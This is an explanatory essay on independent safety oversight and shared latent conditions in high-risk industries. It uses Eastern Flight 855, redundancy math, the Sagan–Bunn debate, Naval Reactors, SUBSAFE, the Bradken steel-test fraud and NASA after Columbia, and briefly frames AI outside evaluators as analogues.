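# Independent safety organizations as a remedy for shared hidden weaknesses, in high-risk industries and in AI

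## Latent conditions, shared failures and what independence means

An independent safety organization checks a hazardous system without belonging to the organization that builds or operates it. Examples include nuclear regulators and air-accident investigators. In artificial intelligence (AI), the nearest equivalents are government testing bodies and outside evaluators, which are private organizations that test models trained by AI companies (developers). Many developers also have their own safety teams, which are separate from the product teams to varying degrees but report to the same chief executive.

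High-risk industries rely on several safeguards at once, so that one can fail without harm. But after accidents, investigators keep finding that an organization's safeguards had weakened together. These safeguards share a budget and a schedule, and often the same people with the same beliefs, so a single cut or mistaken belief can weaken all of them without anyone noticing until something goes wrong. An independent safety organization is meant to prevent this by moving a safeguard outside. How well this works depends on what the outside body still shares with the people it checks.

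### Holes that line up

The usual vocabulary for such accidents comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. His *Human error* (2000) compares the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as pilots or control-room operators, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice ordinarily does no harm, because another slice is solid at that point. An accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

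Holes have two sources. Active failures are errors and violations by the people in direct contact with the system, and they take effect at once. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, which may have been reasonable at the time. These conditions can provoke errors, as understaffing and time pressure do, or leave a lasting hole, such as an alarm nobody trusts, and they may go unnoticed for years. Reason concluded that the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, but people can find and repair latent conditions before anything triggers them.

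Each extra slice stops most of what got through the others if the holes fall at random. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) explains why adding slices can help less than that. The defences of a nuclear plant or an airline differ from one another and sit in different departments, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all. Reason proposed that this was the organization's culture, meaning its shared values and beliefs and the habits they produce. A poor culture increases active failures, because managers neglect training and staff learn that production matters more than the rules. It also adds latent conditions, for instance when managers buy inadequate equipment or let emergency drills lapse. Its most insidious effect, in Reason's view, is that it leaves known holes open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that they could not account for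 tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later conceded that balancing the books should have come first, but "there was always something else more pressing".

Reason's evidence is mostly a list of disasters, which cannot show how many organizations with the same habits never had one. The claim that only culture reaches every slice also seems too strong, since a budget cut, a common supplier or one badly written instruction can do so too. Neither objection refutes the mechanism, and an incident over the sea off Florida is a small-scale example of it.

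On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, a three-engine jet carrying 172 people, left Miami for Nassau. The crew shut down one engine when its oil pressure fell, and turned back. Then the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The crew radioed that the gauges were probably faulty, since the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". The two running engines stopped within about five minutes of each other. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down and used it to land. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in its *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984).

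The night before, two mechanics had replaced the magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil in each engine, and had installed all three plugs without their seals. Both assumed that somebody else had put the seals on. The plugs they usually collected from the foreman's office came with seals, and the ones they drew from the stockroom that night were tagged as serviceable. The work card required new seals and a check for leaks while turning the engines over, but it did not specify how long the check should last. The mechanics gave each engine ten seconds. Eastern's later tests showed that a leak took about twenty seconds to appear. Leaving off the seals was an active failure, and the lack of a specified time on the card was a latent condition that allowed the leak check to miss it.

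### When probabilities multiply

The crew's reasoning was sound except that it assumed the eng

 failures had unrelated causes. In 1982 Eastern's engines of this type stopped in flight about 0.27 times per 1,000 flight-hours, leaving aside trouble with the plugs. If that is the hourly chance for one engine, the chance that three stop in the same hour for unrelated reasons is 0.00027 cubed, or about one in 50 billion. In general, though, the chance that A and B both fail equals the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. We can multiply the two plain failure rates only if A's failure leaves B's chances unchanged, which is what independence means in probability. When a single maintenance lapse has drained the oil from every engine, the chance that a second engine fails given that the first has failed is close to one.

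*Redundancy Killers* (1998) distinguishes pairs of unrelated failures from two kinds of linked pairs, those in which one failure causes the other and those in which an outside event causes both. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) gives examples of linked failures. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 near Jakarta. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large for it to handle and shut down, handing control to an identical computer that shut down for the same reason. The ash and the software fault each produced what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards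 fail for one shared reason.

Engineers know that redundant parts may not fail independently, but they still multiply the parts' failure probabilities because they have few alternatives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wants each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. No laboratory can run a test long enough to show that. But if two independent parts each fail once in 10,000 trials, they fail together once in 100 million, so the manufacturer can calculate its figure without further testing. Manufacturers therefore rely most on the assumption of independence where nobody can measure it. Airliners are about as safe as regulators predict, but Downer credits this mainly to new designs staying close to old ones with long service records. Industries without such records have to rely more on multiplying probabilities.

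The same rule applies to reviews, inspections and audits. As an invented example, suppose 5% of projects have a bad condition, such as a schedule so tight that nobody has time to read the test results. A check misses 50% of fatal defects in those projects and 1% in all others. Apart from the effect of this condition, different checks miss defects independently of each other. A single check then misses 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.45%, of fatal defects.

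If a second check of the same quality always works under the same condition as the first, the chance that both miss is 0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.01², or 1.26%. If its condition is independent, so that a rushed schedule for one check doesn't make a rushed schedule for the other more or less likely, the chance is 3.45% of 3.45%, or 0.12%. If the second check shares the first one's condition in half of cases and has an independent one in the rest, the chance is the average of those two figures, 0.69%.

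| Arrangement | Fatal defects that get through |
|---|---|
| One check | 3.45% |
| Two checks, always under the same condition | 1.26% |
| Two checks, under the same condition half the time | 0.69% |
| Two checks, each with its own condition | 0.12% |

Fully separating the two checks cuts their misses to less than a tenth of what they are when the checks always share a condition. Half separation cuts them by less than half, leaving almost six times as many as full separation. To come within a factor of two of full independence, the second check could share the first one's condition in only about one case in ten. An organization also has some cheap alternatives to a partly independent outside checker. Adding a third internal check, always under the same condition as the other two, would lower the miss rate to 0.63%, slightly better than using a half-separated second check. The organization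 could also make the condition rarer. If it occurred in 1% of projects instead of 5%, two checks that always shared it would have a miss rate of only 0.26%.

The excess over plain multiplication equals the variance of the miss rate across projects, here 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.49², or 1.14 percentage points. If both checks missed 3.45% of defects in every project, there would be no excess. The second check's overall miss rate is only 3.45%, but it is needed only for the defects that the first check lets through, and because of the shared condition it misses 36.5% of those.

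The example is optimistic in assuming that the checkers differ in everything except the condition. Some defects are hard for anyone to see, and experiments have found that separately designed systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Six respects in which a checker can be separate

Organizational independence is separation of this kind applied to a safety function. It comes in degrees, and a safety function can be independent in some respects but not in others. Six respects make the cases in industry and AI easier to compare: reporting line, money, staff, information, the power to stop work, and methods and assumptions. This list is a way to organize the cases, not an established taxonomy, and one could reasonably merge two of the six or add a seventh. Eastern Air Lines and its regulator illustrate most of these respects.

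The reporting line determines who can overrule the checker. The manager of Eastern's Flight Safety Department reported to the vice president for flight operations and safety, so the department was outside maintenance but under an executive who was also responsible for the flying. Whoever sets the budget can also cut a checker's staff without overruling it. In 1983 Eastern abolished the department's analyst and secretary posts, leaving it with two people. The manager told the NTSB that the shortage prevented a complete analysis of trends.

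Staff are separate if the checkers are different people whose careers do not depend on those they check. Eastern promoted its maintenance foremen from among the mechanics. Rules for twin-engined airliners on long ocean routes now generally require airlines to have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Downer likens this to building backup systems to different designs. The rule is sensible, but it would not have saved Flight 855 by itself, because a different mechanic had worked on the engine that the crew shut down first and had made the same assumption about the seals.

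A checker's independence depends partly on what information it gets and from whom. In Reason's account of Chernobyl, a nuclear safety committee in Moscow received notice in January 1986 of the experiment that destroyed the reactor in April, and did not intervene. Grigori Medvedev, a Soviet nuclear engineer, blamed secrecy. He said the industry hid its accidents even from its own specialists, so the committee had no experience from which to judge the danger. Although the committee was far from the plant, it knew no more than the plant's staff did.

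Some checkers can halt or forbid work, while others can only persuade. Eastern's Flight Safety Department could identify a problem, but the department where it arose was responsible for resolving it. The FAA could require changes. In 1981, after the first few incidents with the plugs, its inspector told Eastern that the FAA would impose a procedure if the airline didn't take corrective measures, and Eastern rewrote the work card.

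A checker's methods determine what it looks for, and its assumptions are what it takes for granted. Between September 1981 and the accident, Eastern had twelve incidents with badly installed plugs or faulty seals, and the FAA's inspector knew of every one. After the card changed, both Eastern and the FAA blamed the individual mechanic each time. The FAA's follow-up consisted of evaluating Eastern's investigation and making sure that the airline had disciplined and retrained the people involved. Neither asked why mechanics kept making the same mistake with a card that looked clear.

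The FAA did not answer to Eastern, had its own money and inspectors, received the relevant facts and could compel changes. It still missed the problem, and the NTSB named its failure as a contributing cause. A checker should therefore not be scored by counting the ways in which it is separate, because a single shared belief is enough to make it miss a latent condition that depends on that belief. Methods and assumptions may also be the hardest of the six to separate, because they don't appear on an organization chart. Similarly, Downer argues that engineering teams with similar professional backgrounds, given the same problem in the same terms, tend to arrive at similar designs even when they never speak to each other.

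### When another checker makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, thought an extra checker could be worse than a waste of money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned of three ways extra guards could make a site less secure.

An added safeguard can itself bring down the whole system, which Sagan called a common-mode error. At a nuclear site, for example, one of the new guards might work for the attackers. Downer imagines an aircraft with deliberately terrible engines. Each has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines increase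 the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing every engine. Forden retells another case from Sagan's earlier work in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. Had it hit the radar, both sources would have gone silent together, and commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

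The second route is diffused responsibility, which Sagan calls "social shirking". People take less care when they know that others are also checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applied this to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman guessed that the defect survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but hardworking reviewers who all relied on the same drawings could have missed it just as easily.

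The remaining route is greater risk-taking, in which people who trust a backup use up the safety margin it gives them. Downer cites the space shuttle Challenger, where NASA had long known that the O-rings sealing the booster rockets' joints were a problem but was reassured by the backup ring behind each one.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that guards are not interchangeable, but denied that much follows from this about how many to employ. His paper *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much Sagan's illustration depended on its assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is completely ineffective. If each additional guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes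 more effective than it ever is in Sagan's version, and its effectiveness never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. No public data were available to choose between these models.

Adding guards can also improve security. Guards who expect to lose may run, and a larger force gives them a reason to stay and fight. With more guards, a site can adopt a two-person rule, so that nobody is ever alone where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A single turncoat may decide a fight against three attackers if there are five guards, but probably not if there are twenty. The harm that Sagan described is possible, but whether it occurs depends largely on how the force is designed.

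With the invented figures used earlier, two fully independent checks beat one careful check until shirking makes each miss 18.6% of defects, more than five times the original rate. Two checks that always share their bad condition lose this advantage once each misses 5.7%, if carelessness raises the miss rate in the same proportion in good and bad projects. Shirking is therefore far more dangerous when the checkers already share a weakness. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, found something similar in a computer simulation of a guard force. Infiltration by insiders could make extra hiring backfire, and shirking made that effect worse. Overconfidence alone caused no reversal but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation used Sagan's hypotheses and held the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grew, so it shows that the mechanisms are consistent with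 one another, but not how often they operate.

Bunn's solution to the stalemate was to gather data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to undergo periodically. But guards know when a test is happening and are less likely to shirk that day. Bunn also wanted teams independent of the guard force to design the exercises, since guards were unlikely to look seriously for signs of their own shirking.

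## Naval Reactors and the US submarine safety programme

The US Navy's nuclear submarine programme is often cited as an example of effective safety checking, and NASA tried to copy its arrangements after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Two organizations, which are often confused, share the work. Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor and the rest of the propulsion plant. SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and bring it back to the surface. Naval Reactors has no separate safety office, because it treats safety as part of every engineer's job. SUBSAFE, by contrast, splits authority between three offices so that a manager with a schedule to meet cannot approve an exception to a safety requirement.

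### One director in two departments

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years, held positions at the same time in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled American nuclear technology. He explained the arrangement to Congress two months after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979). Governments usually divide such responsibilities, but Rickover thought it would not have worked to make one person responsible for naval reactors in the Navy and another in the commission, or to put research, construction, training and repair under different people, because "shared responsibility really means that no one is responsible".

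The second position also gave Rickover another source of support when the Navy disagreed with him. He said that Congress and the civilian agency had supported him fully for more than thirty years, while the Navy and the Department of Defense had not done so consistently. Part of the programme's money still came through the civilian side in 2000, when its director, Admiral Frank L. Bowman, testified on that budget and stressed his direct access to the secretaries of both departments (*Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*, 2000).

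Rickover retired in 1982, and President Reagan preserved the arrangement in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). One person heads both the Navy unit and the unit in the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's role. The director needs the president's approval and a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. A naval officer in the post holds the rank of admiral, the same as the Chief of Naval Operations, to whom the director reports. The appointment lasts eight years. The secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end it early only if both agree, so a Navy secretary frustrated by delays cannot remove the director alone.

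The order also gives the director a say in choosing the people who operate and maintain the reactors, including those who don't work for Naval Reactors. Bowman (2003) recounted in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that Congress put the order's provisions into law in 1984 and 1999. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps them in force until another law changes them, so a later president cannot simply withdraw the order.

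These rules protect the director from the pressure of the fleet's schedule better than an ordinary Navy post would, but not completely, since the Chief of Naval Operations also wants ships at sea. They protect the whole engineering organization rather than a group of checkers inside it.

### Why Naval Reactors has no safety office

In September 2003 Thomas Beckett, the deputy director, described the organization to the federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites. Its headquarters had 380 people, about half of them engineers. They managed 82 warships with 103 operating reactors, including those used for training, and more than 900 suppliers. Headquarters also had its own representatives at the laboratories and other sites, who reported directly to the admiral.

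Storm Kauffman, the director of reactor safety, testified alongside Beckett and compared this reporting to a race to be the first to tell others about a problem. If one person plays down bad news, the admiral should hear it from somebody else. Kauffman also said that Naval Reactors tended to hire only people straight out of college, so that it could train them to be sceptical from the start. New engineers spent six months at its own reactor school.

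Naval Reactors runs the design work, approves it and oversees the result. Technical standards usually begin in discussions between its headquarters and the main contractors. The contractors write a detailed proposal, every affected group at headquarters reviews it, and the contractors have to resolve the comments. Most departures from an issued standard need written approval from headquarters. Important decisions need the agreement of the programme manager and all the relevant technical managers, according to NASA's comparison of itself with Naval Reactors (NASA, 2003). A materials specialist can therefore hold up a decision that the programme manager wants, but both work for the same director.

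NASA found that Naval Reactors had built safety into ordinary work so thoroughly that a dedicated safety office was "unnecessary". One argument for leaving safety with the engineers and managers who do the work and answer for its results is that a separate office would let them treat it as somebody else's problem, which Sagan called social shirking. Naval Reactors applies the same reasoning to its suppliers. Kauffman told the board that contractors should keep the work safe as though headquarters weren't there, and that headquarters remains responsible too.

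The other argument concerns technical knowledge. Rickover thought only people who understood the details could run such work properly, and he had no patience with managers who relied on general techniques. He described an admiral with failing ships who asked him for a copy of one procedure, hoping a checklist would fix them. A safety officer who knows the procedures but not the machinery would be in much the same position.

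One objection is that engineers become attached to their own designs. Rickover warned Congress of this, saying that people who have put time and energy into a project find it hard to admit they were wrong. He said he had several times stopped work to redesign or rebuild equipment. He also refused to thin the radiation shielding to make ships lighter. Removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would have cut its weight by only 2% but raised the crew's exposure tenfold. These examples show that a line organization can put safety ahead of performance when its director insists, but they don't show who would have stopped Rickover if he had been wrong.

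Rickover, the best-known advocate of line responsibility, also included independent safety reviews in his programme, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Inside Naval Reactors, managers are supposed to seek out criticism when nobody disagrees with a proposal. This rule is sensible for an organization whose engineers mostly learned the subject in the same place, but the critics will usually share the training of the people they criticize.

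Rickover reported in 1979 that no naval reactor had had an accident in more than 1,800 reactor-years of operation. The true rate could still be as high as one accident in 600 reactor-years, using the usual 95% limit. The record also cannot isolate the effect of having no safety office, because the programme had conservative designs, full-scale prototypes on land and long training as well. Rickover himself warned against picking out one element as the key to its success.

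### The loss of Thresher

A submarine can be unsafe even if its reactor is safe. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction.

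Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system had probably frozen and blocked the pipes, and the tanks emptied too slowly to offset the flooding.

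The shipyard had already found signs of this latent condition. During Thresher's last maintenance period, it used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of the joints, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent fell short of the standard. If the rest failed at the same rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine were substandard.

### Three offices that must agree

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification requirements that December. The programme deals only with watertightness and the ability to recover from flooding. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactor safety. SUBSAFE applies to design, materials, manufacture and testing, and then to every repair for the rest of the submarine's life.

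By 2003, authority rested with three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, and with a senior official who signed the certificate.

| Office or official | What it decides | How it can stop a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and management of the work | Declining to submit the submarine for certification |
| Technical authority | The technical requirements and any exceptions to them | Refusing an exception, or withholding approval of the certification documents |
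| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Management of SUBSAFE and audits of everyone who does SUBSAFE work | Withholding approval of the certification documents |
| Certifying official | Whether the submarine is ready for sea trials | Refusing to certify it |

A technical authority is the person or office that owns the technical requirements and alone may grant exceptions to them. If a part does not meet them, the programme manager can explain what replacing it would cost, but cannot accept the risk of keeping it. The technical authority must identify that risk, discuss it with the other two offices and then decide. Sullivan described such exceptions as rare.

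The separation between safety and other responsibilities was weaker at higher levels. The executive responsible for buying a new submarine also certified it. For a submarine coming out of major maintenance, the certifying official was the head of the directorate that supported submarines in service, which also contained the safety office. Both officials had reasons to want the boat at sea. As a safeguard, they could sign only after confirming that everyone concerned agreed, and after discussing and resolving any dissent. Another review followed the sea trials, before the submarine could operate without restrictions.

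All of these decisions depend on records made when the work is done, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. They include weld forms, pressure-test results and approved exceptions, with the signature of the worker who certifies that the job met the requirements. The Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Sullivan said that without these records the Navy cannot certify a submarine, however good the work was and whoever did it. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair must create new records. The rule prevents managers from vouching for work based on a contractor's reputation, but it also means that the checkers mostly examine documents written by the people they check.

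SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, uses two kinds of audit. In a certification audit, auditors check a planned sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment at the end of construction or major maintenance. In a functional audit, they check whether an organization's procedures can produce work fit to certify, and they watch some of the work in progress. The Navy audits private shipyards, its own yards, the fleet and the headquarters that runs SUBSAFE. It also stations a supervising authority at each contractor. NASA (2002) highlighted this arrangement, in which managers check compliance during the work and a separate organization checks it again.

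In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in September 1985 it set up the safety and quality assurance office as an independent organization. The office's audits found discrepancies, and a number of SUBSAFE components had failed. A senior review group then found that people had grown complacent after years of success and were beginning to treat requirements as goals. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. Both the requirements and an audit programme begun in 1963 had been in force throughout, so separate checkers can evidently grow complacent along with the people they check. The evaluation is also a good sign, though, because the Navy started it without a submarine loss to prompt it.

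### What the loss record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Between the start of SUBSAFE and Sullivan's testimony in October 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, so the Navy had not lost any certified submarine.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those forty years. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, but SUBSAFE is not the only other possible explanation. The early period included two world wars, and most of the fleet was diesel-electric. A fair comparison would count losses per submarine per year at sea, for similar boats in similar conditions. The United States has lost only two nuclear submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, which is too few to estimate how much the risk changed.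 Scorpion is also weak evidence about certification, because the Navy believes SUBSAFE would not have prevented the cause of its loss.

The Navy also made many changes at once. It restricted the depth of all its submarines while it investigated Thresher, reviewed the design, and adopted the inquiry's recommendations on how to build and operate submarines. Stricter requirements might have prevented most of the later losses even if the programme managers had checked their own compliance. The separate safety office is even harder to credit because the Navy lost no certified submarine in either the 22 years before it made that office independent or the 18 years after.

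The record is still some evidence that SUBSAFE works, because a series of certified submarines sinking from flooding would have counted heavily against it. But a submarine can be out of compliance for decades without sinking, so losses are a poor measure of whether the checks are accurate.

### The Bradken castings

Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist in Tacoma, Washington, had been falsifying tests on submarine steel for eighteen years when Sullivan testified. The foundry where she worked cast high-strength steel parts for submarine hulls, and the steel company Bradken acquired it in 2008. From 1985 to 2017, Thomas changed failing results to passing ones for more than 240 batches, about half of those the foundry produced for the Navy. The fraud affected 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).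 Thomas pleaded guilty and received a 30-month prison sentence.

Many of the false results came from toughness tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit (minus 73 Celsius). According to *Feds*, Johnson's (2020) report for the Associated Press, Thomas told investigators that this may have been because the temperature was "a stupid requirement". Engineers may reasonably question a requirement, and SUBSAFE has a procedure for doing so. Thomas in effect granted more than 240 exceptions without the knowledge of the technical authority, which alone could grant them.

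The foundry was at the bottom of a long chain. It sold castings, directly or through other firms, to the two shipbuilders, which delivered finished submarines to the Navy. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government contends that Bradken's internal controls failed to catch the fraud. Two earlier owners had not caught it either. Above the foundry and its owners were the shipbuilders, the Navy's supervisors at the shipyards, the safety office's auditors and the officials who certified each submarine. They worked for different organizations and had different interests, and most would have had good reason to reject bad steel.

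They most likely failed because they all depended on one set of numbers. Some of the tests were destructive, including one that breaks a notched sample to measure how much impact the steel can absorb. Nobody can repeat that test on a finished hull casting without cutting into it. In *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022), a warning to nuclear sites that might have bought the same foundry's products, the Department of Energy judged that routine inspections would probably have missed the defects for this reason. An auditor who asked for the evidence would have found a complete, signed record with a passing result. Once Thomas had altered the number, the next checker was almost certain to miss the problem, however independent that checker was in other respects.

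This explanation is an inference, because the Justice Department's accounts describe the fraud but not what Navy auditors examined in Tacoma. The auditors may have visited the laboratory and looked at the wrong records. *Metallurgist Pleads Guilty to Faking Tests on U.S. Nuclear-Sub Steel* (The Maritime Executive, 2021) reports that the foundry had two sets of books, one with the accurate results and another with those it reported to customers. Investigators later measured the extent of the fraud by comparing the company's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. An auditor with access to the internal records could have made the same comparison years earlier.

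In 2017 Bradken was preparing a metallurgist to replace Thomas, who was about to retire, and the metallurgist noticed suspicious results and altered test cards. The metallurgist shared Thomas's employer, laboratory and reporting line, and so was by most measures less independent than any Navy auditor, but could see the original cards and had played no part in the old results. Thomas had worked at the laboratory for 40 years, and a rule that rotated people through such jobs might have exposed the fraud much sooner.

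The Navy could also have tested some of the steel independently. Thomas falsified results for about seven or eight of roughly fifteen batches a year. If the Navy had sent its own sample from one randomly chosen batch to another laboratory each year, it would have had about an even chance of picking a falsified batch each time. The chance of picking none in five years would have been about 3%. Real tests are less clear-cut because results vary within a batch and one bad result might be dismissed as an accident. Even so, a few independent measurements would have been more useful than many more reviews of the same certificates.

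Nobody has alleged that any of the castings failed at sea, and in 2020 a senior Navy official said that the Navy had dealt with any risk to the submarines in service. Dealing with that risk had cost nearly $14 million by early 2022, including 50,000 hours of engineering work. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), Bradken reported the discrepancies at first but then suggested that they were not fraud, which hindered the Navy's investigation. Even after learning of the fraud, the Navy depended on Bradken for information about how far it went.

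The Navy also depended on Bradken, its leading source of steel castings for submarines and one of very few American foundries certified to supply the nuclear industry. Both shipbuilders were still using the foundry in 2021, according to TWZ's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results*. The safety office could withhold approval from a submarine, but stopping purchases from the foundry would have been much harder. Bradken paid $10.9 million, signed a compliance agreement with the Navy, created posts to oversee the laboratory and installed a records system with controls against fraud. These changes make it harder to enter false results, but Bradken still owns the laboratory that tests its steel.

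## NASA's attempt to copy the Navy after the Columbia accident

NASA had already begun comparing its safety practices with those of the Navy's submarine programmes when the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. The board that investigated the accident wanted NASA to adopt the Navy's separation between the people in charge of safety requirements and the people who have a schedule to meet. NASA set up one version of this separation, dropped it within about two years, and still uses its replacement.

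### The safety office after Challenger

NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, on 28 January 1986. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) describes how the booster rocket's O-rings failed after an unusually cold night and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. A presidential commission under William Rogers complained of "silent safety", a safety system with too little money, staff, independence and authority to speak up. It recommended a safety office with its own workforce and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Its head would report to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

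NASA created a headquarters safety office that July. Chapter 7 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why it was independent mainly on paper. The head of the office set policy but did not direct the safety staff at NASA's field centres, such as Johnson Space Center in Houston. Those staff depended on the programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors proposed central funding, which NASA had not introduced by the time Columbia was lost.

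Programme managers instead bought safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's safety, had a safety staff of one. One official at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. This official advised the programme manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch review of the programme's safety preparations for headquarters. The headquarters office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, so it could in principle object. But it learned about the programme largely through the programme's own adviser, which made its signature a much weaker second check than it should have been.

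A 1996 contract made matters worse by handing most shuttle operations to one company, United Space Alliance. NASA moved from "oversight", which meant inspecting the work, to "insight", which meant tracking it through reviews and statistics, and cut mandatory inspections by more than half. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, reviewed the contract and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

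### Waivers and foam

The shuttle programme controlled cost, schedule and technical requirements, and also exceptions to those requirements, which NASA calls waivers. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these, or 77%, had waivers. NASA granted waivers for parts that it could not redesign or replace, and some parts of any spacecraft have no practical backup, so the high percentage is less damning than it looks. It is more worrying that over a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

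Foam insulation had been falling off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft for 22 years. Each safe landing made the strikes look more like a maintenance problem. In late 2002 a large piece hit a booster rocket. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. The manager who chaired the team in charge of Columbia's mission called that reasoning "lousy", but only after foam had hit Columbia too. Nobody discussed the earlier strike at the readiness review for Columbia's flight. NASA's problem database did not show the trend, because staff entered only strikes formally declared to be anomalies.

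Foam hit Columbia's left wing 81.7 seconds after launch and opened a hole in its heat protection. Sixteen days later, during re-entry, hot gas got into the wing and melted the structure from inside. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The engineers also relied on a damage model from Boeing, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA had predicted that the move would increase risk, so managers knew about this latent condition. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston team worked without guidance from California.

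Safety staff belonged to the groups that assessed the damage and managed the mission, but said little in any of them. The board thought that in a stronger safety culture they would have had the authority to test whether foam could break the wing's panels, as the board later did. A separate budget alone might not have been enough, because the safety staff knew the same history of harmless strikes as everyone else and could have shared the belief that foam was not dangerous, much as the FAA's inspector shared Eastern's belief about careless mechanics. But some engineers at Johnson and at NASA's Langley centre were worried, and their emails never reached the managers making the decisions. An independent office with real authority would have given these engineers somewhere else to take their concerns.

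### What the board recommended

The board used SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation as models. The Aerospace Corporation is a federally funded research organization that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It follows each launch from the design requirements to the countdown, does its own analysis and laboratory tests, and then certifies to the Air Force that the vehicle is ready. The board credited this process with a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison is weak evidence, because the figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing and the two groups of launches may have differed in many other ways.

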